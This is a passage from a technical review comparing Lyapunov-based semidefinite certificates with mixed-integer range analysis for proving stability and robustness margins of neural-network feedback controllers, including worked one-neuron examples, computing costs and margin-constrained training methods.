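δ²‖z‖² − ‖q‖² ≥ 0

where δ is a bound on how much D can amplify a signal. The inequality holds at every step, because the changed weights have no memory. The intervals for the local sectors have to be wider than before, since different weights in one layer change the inputs to the next.

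For the output weight in the one-neuron example, this gives δ = 0.437 for |x| up to 1, which reproduces the lower limit of 0.263. The block also allows the weight to rise by the same amount, to 1.137, though the loop can tolerate weights up to 2.2.

With many weights, the bound δ can be very pessimistic. In a layer with 32 inputs, 32 neurons and eight-bit weights between −1 and 1, rounding changes each weight by less than 0.004, but δ is 0.125 if all the changes add up in the worst way. Random rounding errors would typically give about 0.026. Once the engineer has rounded the weights, D is known, so it is simpler to run the original proof again with the rounded weights than to use the worst case. The block is more useful earlier, when the engineer is still choosing a chip and a number format.

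Pruning deletes weights or whole neurons. Deleting a tanh neuron with output weight c from the last layer changes the command by at most |c|, and by less if the neuron's input stays small. But the size of the weight doesn't determine whether the deletion does harm. In the two-neuron controller u = −1.4 tanh(x) + 0.7 tanh(x), deleting the neuron with the smaller weight doubles the region of attraction, from 3.49 to about 7.0. Deleting the other neuron makes the state grow by 90 percent per step near zero.

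Rounding and pruning can move the equilibrium only if the network has biases. In the one-neuron loop, an error of 0.01 in an output bias moves the equilibrium by about 0.02.

The MILP comparison also works here for ReLU networks, because the framework of Schwan and colleagues accepts any two controllers that a MILP can represent. The original network can be the reference and the compressed one the copy. The original then needs a Lyapunov function with a known decrease.

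### Bounds on the network's slope

The Lipschitz bound that Talukder and Kumar use to handle uncertain plant parameters also covers changes to the network. In *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability* (2021), they split the controller into a linear gain and a network that adds a correction, and the bound applies only to the correction. They search together for the gain, the bound and the region of safe starting states. Since a larger bound usually means a smaller region, the designer sets a weight that balances the two.

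Such a bound makes later changes to the network quick to check. If the engineer rounds, prunes or retrains the network, the certificate still holds as long as the new network satisfies the Lipschitz bound and outputs zero at the equilibrium.

In the one-neuron loop, using a Lipschitz bound shrinks the certified region. We can write the controller as −0.7x plus the correction 0.7(x − tanh(x)). The linear part alone halves the state at every step, so the loop tolerates any correction with a slope below 0.5. The slope of this correction is 0.7 tanh²(x), which stays below 0.5 only for |x| up to 1.24. If we bound the correction divided by x instead of its slope, the certified region grows back to 3.49. This works because stability at zero depends only on the size of the correction relative to the distance from zero, whereas a Lipschitz bound also limits how much the correction can change between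 any two other states.

A single Lipschitz bound also ignores direction. A pendulum controller that always pushes against the tilt has the same Lipschitz constant as one that pushes with it, but the second makes the pendulum fall faster. Upper and lower bounds on each partial derivative, the rate at which a command changes with one input while the others stay fixed, can distinguish the two. The LMI can use these bounds much like sector bounds. In the one-neuron loop, the controller's slope lies between −0.7 and −0.2 for |x| up to 1.24. The next state therefore changes by 0.5 to 1 times as much as the current one, which proves stability without a separate linear gain.

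### Noise on the inputs

If the controller receives x + n instead of x, with the noise n no larger than ν, its command is off by at most ν times the controller's Lipschitz constant, which is 0.7 for the one-neuron loop. We can compare this error with the slack of an invariant set.

| States | Slack | Noise tolerated according to the Lipschitz constant | Noise actually tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
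| \|x\| ≤ 1 | 0.333 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| \|x\| ≤ 3 | 0.097 | 0.14 | 1.72 |

The last column comes from the worst case, where the state is at the edge of the set and noise makes it look closer to zero. At x = 3 with noise of −1.7, the controller reads 1.3 and its command is −0.603 instead of −0.697, still just enough to keep the state below 3. The Lipschitz constant describes the neuron near zero, where it is most sensitive, but the slack is smallest at the edge, where the neuron is saturated and hardly reacts to noise. The Lipschitz constant therefore underestimates the tolerated noise for |x| up to 3 by a factor of about 12.

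## Which approach certifies more, and at what computing cost?

For the one-neuron loop with |x| up to 3, both approaches certify stability when the actuator loses up to 14 percent of every command. If the actuator also has memory, a Lyapunov proof still certifies 14 percent, but a step-by-step output range analysis fails at 10 percent. Writing the same controller with two neurons shrinks the Lyapunov region from 3.49 to 1.37, but does not affect a range analysis that describes the network exactly.

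| | Lyapunov function with quadratic constraints (SDP) | Exact output range analysis (MILP) |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | the state converges to the equilibrium | the state is inside a given set at a given step |
| For how long | all time | k steps, or all time if the set is invariant |
| Perturbations | unmodelled dynamics, delays, actuator and parameter errors | errors with a known limit at each step |
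| Activation functions | any with a sector or slope bound, such as tanh and ReLU | piecewise linear, such as ReLU |
| Plants | linear, plus nonlinear blocks with quadratic constraints | linear or piecewise linear |
| Starting states | an ellipsoid | a polytope |
| If the test fails | no certificate of this form exists | the solver returns a state that violates the condition |
| Cost grows with | neurons and filter states | neurons times steps, exponentially in the worst case |

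The table describes the standard forms, which have exceptions. For tanh networks, *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) lists satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logical search with arithmetic, as the exact alternative to mixed-integer programs. A semidefinite program can also start from an exact description of the network. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) describes each ReLU neuron exactly with polynomial equations and inequalities. It also proposes two new activation functions that resemble tanh and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) and can also be described exactly.

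### Errors with memory

Suppose the actuator in the one-neuron loop has a norm-bounded error of 10 percent, meaning that the sum of its squared errors up to any step is at most 1 percent of the sum of the squared commands. Near |x| = 3 the commands are at most 0.70, so the error in the first step is at most 0.07. If the error is zero in the first k − 1 steps, it can be larger in step k, up to 0.07√k.

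Range analysis needs an error limit for each step, so it has to assume the largest possible error every time. Its bound on |x| goes from 3 to 2.97, 2.97, 2.99 and 3.03, and then grows without limit. The real state can't follow this path, because every error uses up part of a shared budget. The Lyapunov proof adds up the errors over all steps, so it counts the budget only once. An engineer could add the unused budget to the range analysis as an extra state, but finding an invariant set for that larger system is nearly the same task as finding the Lyapunov function.

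Many errors have no such budget. A rounded command, for example, is off by at most half a rounding step, no matter how small earlier errors were. Range analysis handles these errors well, and the slack of an invariant set gives the exact size they can reach before the state could leave the set.

### What a failed test means

If an SDP has no solution, the loop may still be stable, and a larger SDP might prove it. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) uses a family of SDPs in which larger ones can describe more complicated certificates. But the paper also proves that stability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every linear plant and every ReLU network whether the loop is stable. So no formula can give the required size of the SDP in advance. For some stable loops, every SDP in the family may fail.

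Detailleur and colleagues cite a result that deciding asymptotic stability is in general NP-hard even when the network has a single neuron, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. With only one neuron, the difficulty must come from the plant.

Even a solved SDP isn't always a certificate. Detailleur and colleagues show this with the unstable loop x(k+1) = 2x(k) and the function

V(x) = (x² − 4)² / 5

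On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, V decreases at every step, so the SDP for this interval has a solution. But within the interval V is highest at the equilibrium, and it decreases because the state is moving away from it. The proof also needs a level set of V that lies inside the interval, and none does, because every level set includes the points ±2, where V is zero. Existing implementations of this method therefore solve another optimisation problem to find the level set. The quadratic functions in the LMI of Yin and colleagues avoid this difficulty, because a positive definite P makes V lowest at the equilibrium.

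A completed MILP gives a definite answer, but only to the question it encodes. For example, a MILP can check whether every state with |x| up to 3 in the piecewise-linear version of the one-neuron loop reaches the linear region (|x| ≤ 1) in six steps. The solver can return x = 3 as a counterexample, because that state has only fallen to 2.01 by then. This disproves the six-step claim, but the same state enters the linear region three steps later and converges. Similarly, a state that leaves a polytope after one step proves that the polytope isn't invariant, but the loop may still be stable.

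In either case, an engineer can simulate the loop from the returned state to see whether it diverges, or use the state to improve the controller. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) uses a mixed-integer program to either certify that a learned Lyapunov function meets the stability conditions or find counterexamples, which it then uses to improve both the function and the controller.

If the solver runs out of time on a MILP, it has neither proved nor disproved the claim. Its current bound on the maximum is still valid, though, and may be enough to prove a weaker claim, such as one with a larger target set.

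### Why filters make the SDP expensive

Without filters, the SDP grows fairly slowly. For a plant with four states and a controller with 1,000 neurons, P has ten distinct entries, the sector bounds add 1,000 multipliers, and the LMI has 1,004 rows.

Off-by-one constraints add a filter state for every neuron, so P grows to 1,004 rows and has 504,510 independent entries, each of which is an unknown. Standard interior-point solvers build a square matrix with one row for each unknown, and at eight bytes per entry that matrix alone would take about 2 terabytes. Tighter constraints can enlarge the certified region considerably, but in large networks they may be practical for only a few neurons.

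Including uncertainty in the plant takes much less computation. A norm-bounded actuator error adds one row per command and a single multiplier, however many neurons the network has. Finding the largest margin by bisection then multiplies the computing time by the number of values tried, typically 10 to 20.

### Why steps make the MILP expensive

The exact encoding needs one binary variable per ReLU neuron at each step, unless bounds on the neuron's input show that it never switches. The piecewise-linear one-neuron loop can take up to nine steps to reach the linear region from |x| ≤ 3, which requires 18 binary variables. From |x| ≤ 3.49, it can take up to 31 steps, which requires 62. The LMI for the tanh loop has the same two unknowns for every region.

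Tight input bounds help even for neurons that do switch, because they let the solver discard cases earlier. Schwan and colleagues recommend computing these bounds with interval arithmetic or small linear programs. In the worst case, the computation their method requires still grows exponentially with the number of neurons and with the number of constraints in the predictive controller that serves as the reference. That worst case takes more computation than explicit model predictive control, which computes the whole piecewise-linear control law in advance, but the solver can usually skip most of the cases.

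This computation runs only once, before the controller goes into use. Schwan and colleagues verified a small network controller for the power converter against a predictive controller. The network computes each command in at most 27.5 microseconds on a cheap microcontroller.

### Published computing times

| Source | Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | SDP with uncertain parameters | 8 states, 16 to 32 tanh neurons | 0.32 s |
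| Wang and colleagues | full SDP | 1 or 5 states, 3,000 neurons | solved, but out of memory at 4,000 neurons |
| Dutta and colleagues | MILP for the range of commands | 2 inputs, 1,500 ReLU neurons | just under 10 minutes |
| Fabiani and Goulart | MILP for the worst error in copying a predictive controller | 4 to 8 states, 41 to 73 ReLU neurons | 13 s to 35 minutes |
| *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* | training with a mixed-integer check | planar quadrotor | two runs stopped at the 6-hour limit |

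These tests were run on different problems and different computers, so the table shows only what is feasible. The runs in the last row may also include many separate checks. Still, the MILP times depend on much more than the number of neurons, as Dutta and colleagues found with their much smaller random networks. The size of an SDP is known in advance, so an engineer can estimate fairly well whether it will fit in memory.

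### Networks with thousands of layers

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues removed most of the SDP's dependence on network depth. They split the large LMI into a part for the plant and a part for the network, linked by a few shared matrices. An algorithm for estimating Lipschitz bounds goes through the network layer by layer and condenses all but the last layer into small matrices. The remaining LMIs involve only the plant, the uncertain block and the last two layers. If they have no solution, the method adjusts the shared matrices and tries again, for up to ten rounds in the experiments.

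A small-gain test is simpler, but it replaces the whole network with a single Lipschitz bound and so loses information about direction. The shared matrices keep part of that information.

One experiment uses a five-state plant, an uncertain block and networks with 50 neurons per layer. The figures in the table are upper bounds on how strongly the loop amplifies differences between two disturbances, so lower is better. For the small-gain and reduced tests, the table lists the best result from several Lipschitz algorithms.

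| Test | 20 layers | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SDP | 7.76 | 7.68 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Reduced test | 7.91 | 7.75 | 7.98 | 7.72 |
| Small-gain test | 9.82 | 9.20 | 9.72 | 10.29 |

At 5,000 layers, the network has 250,000 neurons. The full LMI would have slightly more than 250,000 rows, while the largest LMI in the reduced test has 108 rows. The computations ran on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. At this depth, the most accurate Lipschitz algorithm ran out of memory and another took more than an hour, but the faster ones finished.

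A spacecraft docking example uses a more realistic controller. Its network has two layers of 256 tanh neurons and a small output layer, and each thruster's gain can vary by 5 percent. The full SDP gives an amplification bound of 1.15, the reduced test 1.23 and the small-gain test 1.79. The certified stability margin is one divided by this bound, so the margin from the reduced test is about 7 percent smaller than the margin from the full SDP, and the margin from the small-gain test is 36 percent smaller.

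The method helps less with shallow controllers. In a network with two hidden layers, the last two layers are the whole network, so the reduced LMI is as large as the full one. This applies to the pendulum and car controllers of Yin and colleagues, but the full SDP can handle their 64 neurons.

The assumptions are also restrictive. The plant must be linear apart from the uncertain block, and every activation function must have a slope between 0 and 1 for all inputs. As with the global sector, the plant must therefore be stable without the network. In the docking example, a linear quadratic regulator stabilises the spacecraft and the network only adds a correction.

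It guarantees that any two trajectories approach each other, which does not always mean that they converge to an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues give an example with a time-varying perturbation in which the test succeeds but no trajectory settles at a fixed point. If one trajectory converges to a point, all the others converge to it too. This is always the case when the loop has an equilibrium, because staying at the equilibrium is itself a trajectory. If the method finds no certificate in its ten rounds, it reports "unknown", since the full LMI may still have a solution.

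### Results on the same loop

Published comparisons of an SDP certificate with an exact MILP on the same loop appear to be rare. The closest match is the pendulum in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, where an LMI certified a region with an area of 0.80 and a neural network verifier certified one with an area of 6.0 for the same input uncertainty. Such a verifier is a form of range analysis because it bounds a function over boxes of states. Here, though, that function is the change in a Lyapunov function, so the comparison mainly shows how much smaller the certified region can be when an LMI replaces the network with inequalities.

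Other comparisons each cover a single family of methods. Wang and colleagues compare their test with other SDPs and with small-gain tests, and Schwan and colleagues compare two methods that use mixed-integer programs. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Karg and Lucia report computing times, so even a rough comparison of their methods would require new experiments.

Comparing the methods on examples that share a name would be misleading. Hu and colleagues, Schwan and colleagues, and Karg and Lucia all have an example called a double integrator, but their networks differ, and Karg and Lucia's printed matrix describes an oscillator. A fair test would use one linear plant and one ReLU network, require both methods to cover the same starting set and perturbations, and count the time each takes to complete its search for the margin.

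### Handing over from one proof to the other

The two approaches combine well if the Lyapunov certificate is good near the equilibrium but too loose further out. Karg and Lucia already use a proof in two stages, with range analysis for six steps and a linear argument after that. If a Lyapunov certificate with a margin replaces the linear argument, the proof can also cover model errors:

1. An LMI with tight local sectors certifies an ellipsoid around the equilibrium for a chosen perturbation size.
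2. The engineer picks a polytope inside the ellipsoid, because a MILP can only check flat sides.
3. Range analysis shows that every starting state reaches the polytope within k steps, with the perturbation included at each step.

The perturbation needs care at the moment of handover. The Lyapunov proof assumes that the unknown block starts at rest, but after k steps an actuator with memory may have stored energy. For a norm-bounded block, the earlier commands limit how much. If the handover happens at step K, then at every later step N

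V(x(N)) ≤ V(x(K)) + μδ² Σ p(k)², summed over the steps before K

where p is the command, δ is the error bound and μ is the multiplier from the LMI. The right side has to stay below the level of V that defines the certified ellipsoid. Range analysis supplies both terms, because it bounds the commands as well as the state.

For the two-neuron controller u = −1.4 tanh(x) + 0.7 tanh(x), the LMI with sector bounds alone certifies nothing beyond |x| = 1.37. Running range analysis first extends the certified region to |x| = 2, with a 10 percent actuator error that may have memory. Range analysis uses the actual tanh function, and its bound on |x| falls to 0.81 after six steps. The LMI then takes over with local sector bounds for |x| up to 1, where it has a solution with V = x² and μ = 3.5. At the handover, V is at most 0.66 and the stored error can add at most 0.08, so |x| stays below 0.87 from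 then on. The local sector bounds therefore hold, and the state converges.

Within |x| ≤ 1, the LMI alone would certify an error of 45 percent. The combined proof covers only 10 percent, because the range analysis used to show that the state reaches this region was done for errors up to 10 percent. With a larger error, the state might never get there.

The combined approach works best when the state reaches the ellipsoid in a few steps. Each additional step adds binary variables and gives the error of an actuator with memory more time to build up. For the one-neuron version of this controller, the combination is unnecessary because the LMI certifies the whole region by itself.

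Another way to combine the methods is to use a mixed-integer program to check that V decreases, as *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* does. The check only has to cover one time step, so the number of binary variables doesn't grow with the length of the trajectory. If V is also a neural network, its neurons need binary variables for both the current state and the next one.

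## Can a network be trained to meet the margins that safety standards ask for?

The reward in reinforcement learning measures performance and usually doesn't include a stability margin. An engineer who computes the margin only after training may find it too small and have to train again. The alternative is to fix the required margin in advance and restrict training to controllers that provably have it.

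### What the rules require

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies transport aircraft under Part 25 of its regulations. Junnarkar and colleagues write that gain and phase margins are part of these regulations, but they cite Part 25 without giving a section or figure.

The FAA's guidance on automatic flight controls long left such figures open. FAA's *Active Flight Controls* (1983), an advisory circular describing one acceptable way to comply with a rule, covered systems that move the control surfaces automatically, for example to reduce the load on the wings. For flight with such a system inoperative, the FAA set no specific limits on handling, flutter margins or stability, and left those criteria to be developed before the system was certified. It cancelled the circular in 2017. A notice from the FAA (1998) shows that it also made policy for fly-by-wire aircraft through special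 conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design. The manufacturer of a neural flight controller would probably have to agree on at least some of the criteria with the regulator.

Without an official figure, the customary 6 decibels and 45 degrees can serve as a target. If the actuator is limited, meeting any such target reduces the range of states from which the loop is guaranteed to recover, however the network is trained. Suppose the command in the one-neuron loop cannot exceed 0.7. If the actuator delivers only a fraction g of each command, no controller can bring back a state beyond 3.5g, because the plant's growth of 0.2x per step exceeds 0.7g.

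| Required margin | Lowest gain factor | Limit on the starting states |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | \|x\| < 3.5 |
| α = 0.353 (3 dB, 20°) | 0.70 | \|x\| < 2.45 |
| α = 0.67 (6 dB) | 0.50 | \|x\| < 1.75 |
| α = 0.83 (45°) | 0.41 | \|x\| < 1.45 |

### Train, test, project

Junnarkar and colleagues want the controller with the highest expected reward among those that stabilise every plant in the required disk. They alternate between improving the reward and restoring the margin:

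1. A reinforcement learning step changes the network's weights to increase the reward.
2. A semidefinite program (SDP) tests whether the new controller has the required disk margin. If it does, training continues from there.
3. If the test fails, they replace the controller with a nearby one that they can certify.

The last step is the difficult one. In the test, the weights are fixed, so the condition is linear in the Lyapunov matrix and the multipliers. The weights are also unknown in the projection, so the condition contains products of unknowns and the problem is no longer convex.

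One option is to keep the Lyapunov matrix and the multipliers from the last successful test and search only for new weights. That problem is convex, but it includes only controllers for which the old certificate is valid, and a better controller may need a different certificate.

Control engineers have long used a change of variables to avoid this limitation. Take a linear controller u = Kx for the plant dx/dt = Ax + Bu. With V = x'Px, stability requires

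(A + BK)'P + P(A + BK) < 0

which contains the product PBK. Multiplying from both sides by Q = P⁻¹ and writing Y for KQ gives

QA' + AQ + Y'B' + BY < 0

This is linear in Q and Y, so a solver can find both at once, and the gain is K = YQ⁻¹.

Junnarkar and colleagues use a version of this trick that also covers neurons and a controller with memory. It makes the projection jointly convex in the transformed controller, the Lyapunov matrix and the neurons' multipliers. Only the multipliers for the disk have to stay fixed during the projection, and these can change whenever a controller passes the test in step 2.

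The point closest to the trained controller in the new variables, Y and Q, is generally not the closest in the network's weights, so it might discard much of what the network has learned. The method therefore uses the first projection only to find a new Lyapunov matrix and new multipliers. It then holds these fixed and searches for the certifiable weights closest to the trained ones.

To see the effect of a projection, suppose the one-neuron controller must meet α = 0.83 for |x| up to 1, and training may change only the output weight, which starts at 0.7. With V = x², the controller passes the disk margin test for weights from about 0.64 to 0.90. If the reward penalises large commands, a training step might lower the weight to 0.5. The controller would then fail the test, and the projection would raise the weight to 0.64. This lower limit is almost exact, since at a weight of 0.634 the state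 could stay at 1 forever with the actuator at 41 percent strength.

Each round ends with a certified controller, so an engineer can stop training after any round. Junnarkar and colleagues suggest starting from a linear controller that already stabilises the plant, so that training begins with a certified controller too. The final controller may not be the best one with the required margin, because reinforcement learning can settle on a poor solution and each projection can undo part of the last improvement.

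### The flexible rod

The method was tested on a cart that carries an upright steel rod 1 metre long with a small mass at its tip. The controller measures the tip's position and pushes the cart with up to 20 newtons to bring the rod to rest at the origin. The network has two internal states and 16 tanh neurons, and the required disk margin is α = 0.353.

They trained every controller three times. The rewards are approximate averages.

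| Controller | Certified margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | none | 3,000 |
| Network with memory | none | 3,000 |
| Network with memory and projection | 3 dB, 20° | 2,250 |
| Linear controller with projection | 3 dB, 20° | 1,500 |

The certified network's reward is a quarter lower than the unconstrained networks' and 50 percent higher than that of the linear controller with the same guarantee. This favours the network, but the linear controller came from the same training procedure, and a conventional design might have done better. The experiment also doesn't include a linear controller without the margin requirement, so it doesn't show how much of the linear controller's lower reward is due to that requirement.

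The reward itself makes these differences hard to interpret. At each of the 2,000 time steps, the controller earns

exp(−‖x‖²) + exp(−u²)

where x is the state of the cart and rod and u is the force, so the maximum is 4,000. A controller that never pushes earns the full force term at every step. That alone is worth 2,000, more than the certified linear controller's entire reward, and the state term adds to it. But such a controller doesn't stabilise anything, since a cart with some initial speed just keeps rolling. Part of the apparent price of the margin may therefore be the price of having to stabilise the cart at all. A training run lasts only two seconds, which gives an unconstrained network little reason to spend force on stopping a slow drift.

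### What the rod's certificate covers

The certificate applies to a rigid rod, but the rod in the simulation bends. Junnarkar and colleagues chose this mismatch to demonstrate design with a simplified model. The certificate also covers the flexible rod if the disk around the rigid model is large enough to include it.

It isn't. Dividing the flexible model's response by the rigid model's gives the factor f that the disk would have to contain. With their masses and damping, and 200 gigapascals for the stiffness of steel (the paper has a misprint here), the factor is

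f = (k + 0.9s − 0.0133s²) / (k + 0.9s + 0.105s²), with k = 6283

At low frequencies, f is close to 1. It reaches 1.43, the largest gain factor in the disk, at about 128 radians per second (20 hertz). The rod resonates at 244 radians per second, where f is about 32. Above the resonance, the tip moves in the opposite direction to the one the rigid model predicts. This is a phase error of almost 180 degrees, which no disk with σ = 0 contains.

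With a linear controller, the resonance still won't destabilize the flexible loop if the loop gain on the rigid model is below about 1/32 at that frequency, which a slow-reacting controller can easily achieve. But this condition has to be checked separately from the disk margin. Structural vibration matters in aircraft certification too. The FAA's *AC 25.629-1C*, on aeroelastic stability, lists the rules for stability augmentation and flight guidance among its related regulations.

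The flexible model is also linear, so a direct remedy would be to use its four states in the same linear matrix inequality (LMI) instead of the rigid model's two. The published change of variables assumes that the controller has as many states as the plant, so the network would also need four states. The certificate also omits the force limit of 20 newtons, and including it would require a local sector bound.

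The certified margin is also well below the customary pair. To see how undemanding α = 0.353 is, consider the rigid cart with an ideal controller that acts like a spring and a damper. If ζ is the damping ratio of the closed loop, its disk margin is

α = 2ζ / √(1 + ζ²)

A margin of 0.353 requires a damping ratio of only 0.18, at which the cart, released from rest, would overshoot its target by 56 percent of the starting distance. Raising the margin to 0.83 requires a damping ratio of 0.46 and reduces the overshoot to 20 percent. The customary margins are therefore achievable on this plant, at least for a controller that can measure speed as well as position. Junnarkar and colleagues note that adjusting α trades reward against robustness, but they report results for only one value, so we don't know how much reward the network would lose at 0.83.

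### When a network is worth the trouble

If a linear controller with the same margin performed equally well, nobody would need the network. Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove that a network can do better in a simple case, in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*. Their plant is

x(k+1) = 1.5 x(k) + u(k), with |u| ≤ 1

and starting states spread evenly between −1 and 1. The cost is the average sum of the squared states, without a discount for later steps in the figures below.

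A linear controller must stay within the command limit for every starting state, so its command can change by at most 1 per unit of x. After the first step, the root-mean-square deviation is therefore still at least half its initial value. Adding memory doesn't help, because the controller has no earlier data at the first step. A network of two ReLU neurons can use a slope of 1.5 near zero and flatten out at the limit. It brings every state with |x| up to 2/3 to zero in one step and all the others in two.

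The network has a cost of 0.361, while every linear controller has a cost of at least 0.417. The network still has a lower cost than any linear controller if the cost includes the squared command with a weight below 8/41, or about 0.2.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui list robustness margins among the open problems, but for this small loop we can calculate the gain margin by hand. For |x| up to 1, the network's effective slope lies between 1 and 1.5. If the actuator delivers g times each command, the state shrinks at every step as long as 1.5 − 1.5g > −1 and 1.5 − g < 1. So g can range from 0.5 to 1.67, which allows an increase of only 4.4 decibels. The best linear controller without memory, u = −x, tolerates values of g from 0.5 to 2.5.

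The network that wins on cost therefore fails a 6-decibel requirement that the linear controller meets. Lowering its slope near zero from 1.5 to 1.25 fixes this:

| Controller | Cost | Tolerated gain factors |
|---|---|---|
| u = −x | 0.444 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Slope 1.5, limited to ±1 | 0.361 | 0.5 to 1.67 |
| Slope 1.25, limited to ±1 | 0.372 | 0.5 to 2 |

Meeting the 6-decibel requirement raises the network's cost by 3 percent, and the network still beats every linear controller. This increase isn't really comparable to the loss of a quarter of the reward in the rod experiment, because the rod's reward favours weak commands, while this cost favours strong ones. Here only the upper gain limit was a problem. The last row covers only gain changes and doesn't guarantee 45 degrees of phase margin.

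Their training procedure is simpler than a projection. They train the network by simulation, test the trained controller with an LMI, and retrain it with a penalty if it fails. During training they enforce only that the network's equations have a unique solution. This isn't guaranteed in an implicit network, because its neurons can feed back into each other within a single time step.

They demonstrate the test on the plant from the one-neuron loop, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), using two neurons with hand-chosen weights. The neurons are leaky ReLUs, which leave positive inputs unchanged and halve negative ones. Their global sector is [0.5, 1], so the proof doesn't have to cover a dead neuron and holds for every starting state even though the plant is unstable. The LMI gives an upper bound of 1.30x₀² on the cost from a starting state x₀, while the exact cost is 1.07x₀². This controller acts like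 u = −1.22x and tolerates gain factors from 0.16 to 1.81. The upper limit is just short of 6 decibels, a factor of 2, again because the controller nearly cancels the state in one step.

### Training against counterexamples

An LMI-based projection can produce only controllers that the LMI can certify, which may exclude good ones. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak therefore leave the projection out of training. They train the controller and a Lyapunov-like function together, then check the result with a neural network verifier.

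Their function V is a quadratic multiplied by a correction from a second network:

V(x) = x'Px · (1 + c tanh(ψ(x) − ψ(0)))

Here ψ is the second network and c is a constant below 1, so V stays positive away from the equilibrium whatever the network learns. In each round, a gradient search looks for the states and disturbances that most violate the conditions on V, and training penalises these violations. Once the search finds no violations for several rounds in a row, the procedure simulates trajectories from a larger set of states and enlarges the training region to include the states whose trajectories converge.

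They tried this on a pendulum with a motor just strong enough to hold it at any angle. In one experiment, the motor's torque could deviate by up to 25 percent from the command. In the other, a disturbance torque acted on the pendulum, and they required the pendulum's motion to stay below 100 times the disturbance, measuring each by the square root of its summed squares. The table gives the certified area in the plane of angle and angular velocity.

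| Method | 25% torque error | Time | Disturbance bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.80 | 2 s | 0.16 | 2 s |
| Verifier, before training | 6.0 | 21 min | 8.2 | 9 min |
| Verifier, trained V | 7.1 | 106 min | 10.8 | 36 min |
| Verifier, trained V and controller | 8.1 | 115 min | 12.5 | 32 min |

The final areas are 10 and 78 times as large as those from the LMI. Most of this increase came from replacing the LMI with the verifier, which multiplied the areas by 7.6 and 51 with the same controller and V. Training the controller and V then increased the areas by a further 35 and 52 percent.

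The guaranteed margins are small. If the motion can be up to 100 times the disturbance, the small-gain rule gives a margin of only 0.01 against an unknown effect that turns the pendulum's motion back into torque. The 25 percent torque error is a gain margin of about 2 decibels in either direction, and the error must stay within 25 percent of the command at every instant. A motor that responds late violates this limit whenever the command passes through zero, so the result implies no phase margin. Getting one would require integral quadratic constraints, which the paper lists as future work.

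### Penalties do not guarantee a certificate

Training can also include a certificate with less computation, by adding a penalty to the reward whenever the LMI fails. In *LMI-Net*, Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2026) measured how often this works for a related task. Their network takes the matrices of a linear plant with two states and returns a linear controller and an ellipsoid that the state should never leave. This could be useful if a plant changes during operation and someone has to recompute its controller quickly.

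A final layer, used instead of a penalty, moves the network's output towards the nearest point that satisfies the LMI. The layer alternates between two corrections. One makes the LMI's matrix consistent with the controller and the ellipsoid, and the other makes it positive semidefinite by setting its negative eigenvalues to zero. For example, the 2×2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere has eigenvalues 3 and −1, and the second correction turns it into a matrix with 1.5 in every entry. Each correction usually partly undoes the other, so the layer repeats them hundreds or thousands of times.

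They tested the trained networks on plants that were more unstable than those in the training set:

| Method | LMI violated | Unstable loops | Time per plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 79.2% | 56.7% | 0.006 ms |
| Layer, 500 repetitions | 14.6% | 0.6% | 0.33 ms |
| Layer, 4,000 repetitions | 3.4% | 0% | 2.6 ms |
| Conventional solver | 0% | 0% | 5.1 ms |

With only a penalty, more than half of the controllers made the plant unstable. Even on plants like those in training, 46.6 percent of the outputs violated the LMI. This count includes violations of any size, so some may be tiny, but even a tiny violation means the LMI proves nothing.

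Tang and colleagues prove that the layer converges to a valid solution if one exists, but it may not have reached one after a finite number of repetitions, as happened in the 3.4 percent of cases. An engineer can detect these cases from the matrix's eigenvalues and use the conventional solver for them. Since that solver takes only twice as long as 4,000 repetitions, the layer is useful mainly where milliseconds matter. The controllers are linear, and the LMI covers bounded disturbances but includes no gain or phase requirement.

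### Training larger networks

The network on the cart had 16 neurons. With many more, solving an SDP at every training step can become too slow. In *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation time for observers, which estimate a plant's state and the disturbances on it from measurements.

The first stage of training uses a condition that takes little compute to check. At thousands of sampled estimation errors, it penalises the network wherever the Lyapunov function V fails to decrease by a set amount. Meeting this condition proves that V decreases only in a small neighbourhood of each successful sample, so the points in between remain unproven. The second stage therefore starts from the resulting weights and uses gradient descent to minimise the largest eigenvalue of the LMI's matrix. Once that eigenvalue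 is negative, the LMI holds and the certificate is complete, without a call to an SDP solver.

Their test case for training time was a model of the X-29, an experimental aircraft, with an observer of 576 neurons.

| Training | Time | Estimation error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples only | 100 s | 1.03 m | no |
| LMI only | 2,210 s | 0.27 m | yes |
| Samples, then LMI | 895 s | 0.22 m | yes |

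A direct LMI solver failed at this size. The first stage, which takes little compute, cut the total time by 60 percent and gave the smallest estimation error. The paper outlines how the same approach could train recurrent controllers, but its experiments certify only the observer's estimation error. A certified observer can still be part of an unstable loop, so a stability margin for the aircraft would also have to account for the controller that uses the estimates.
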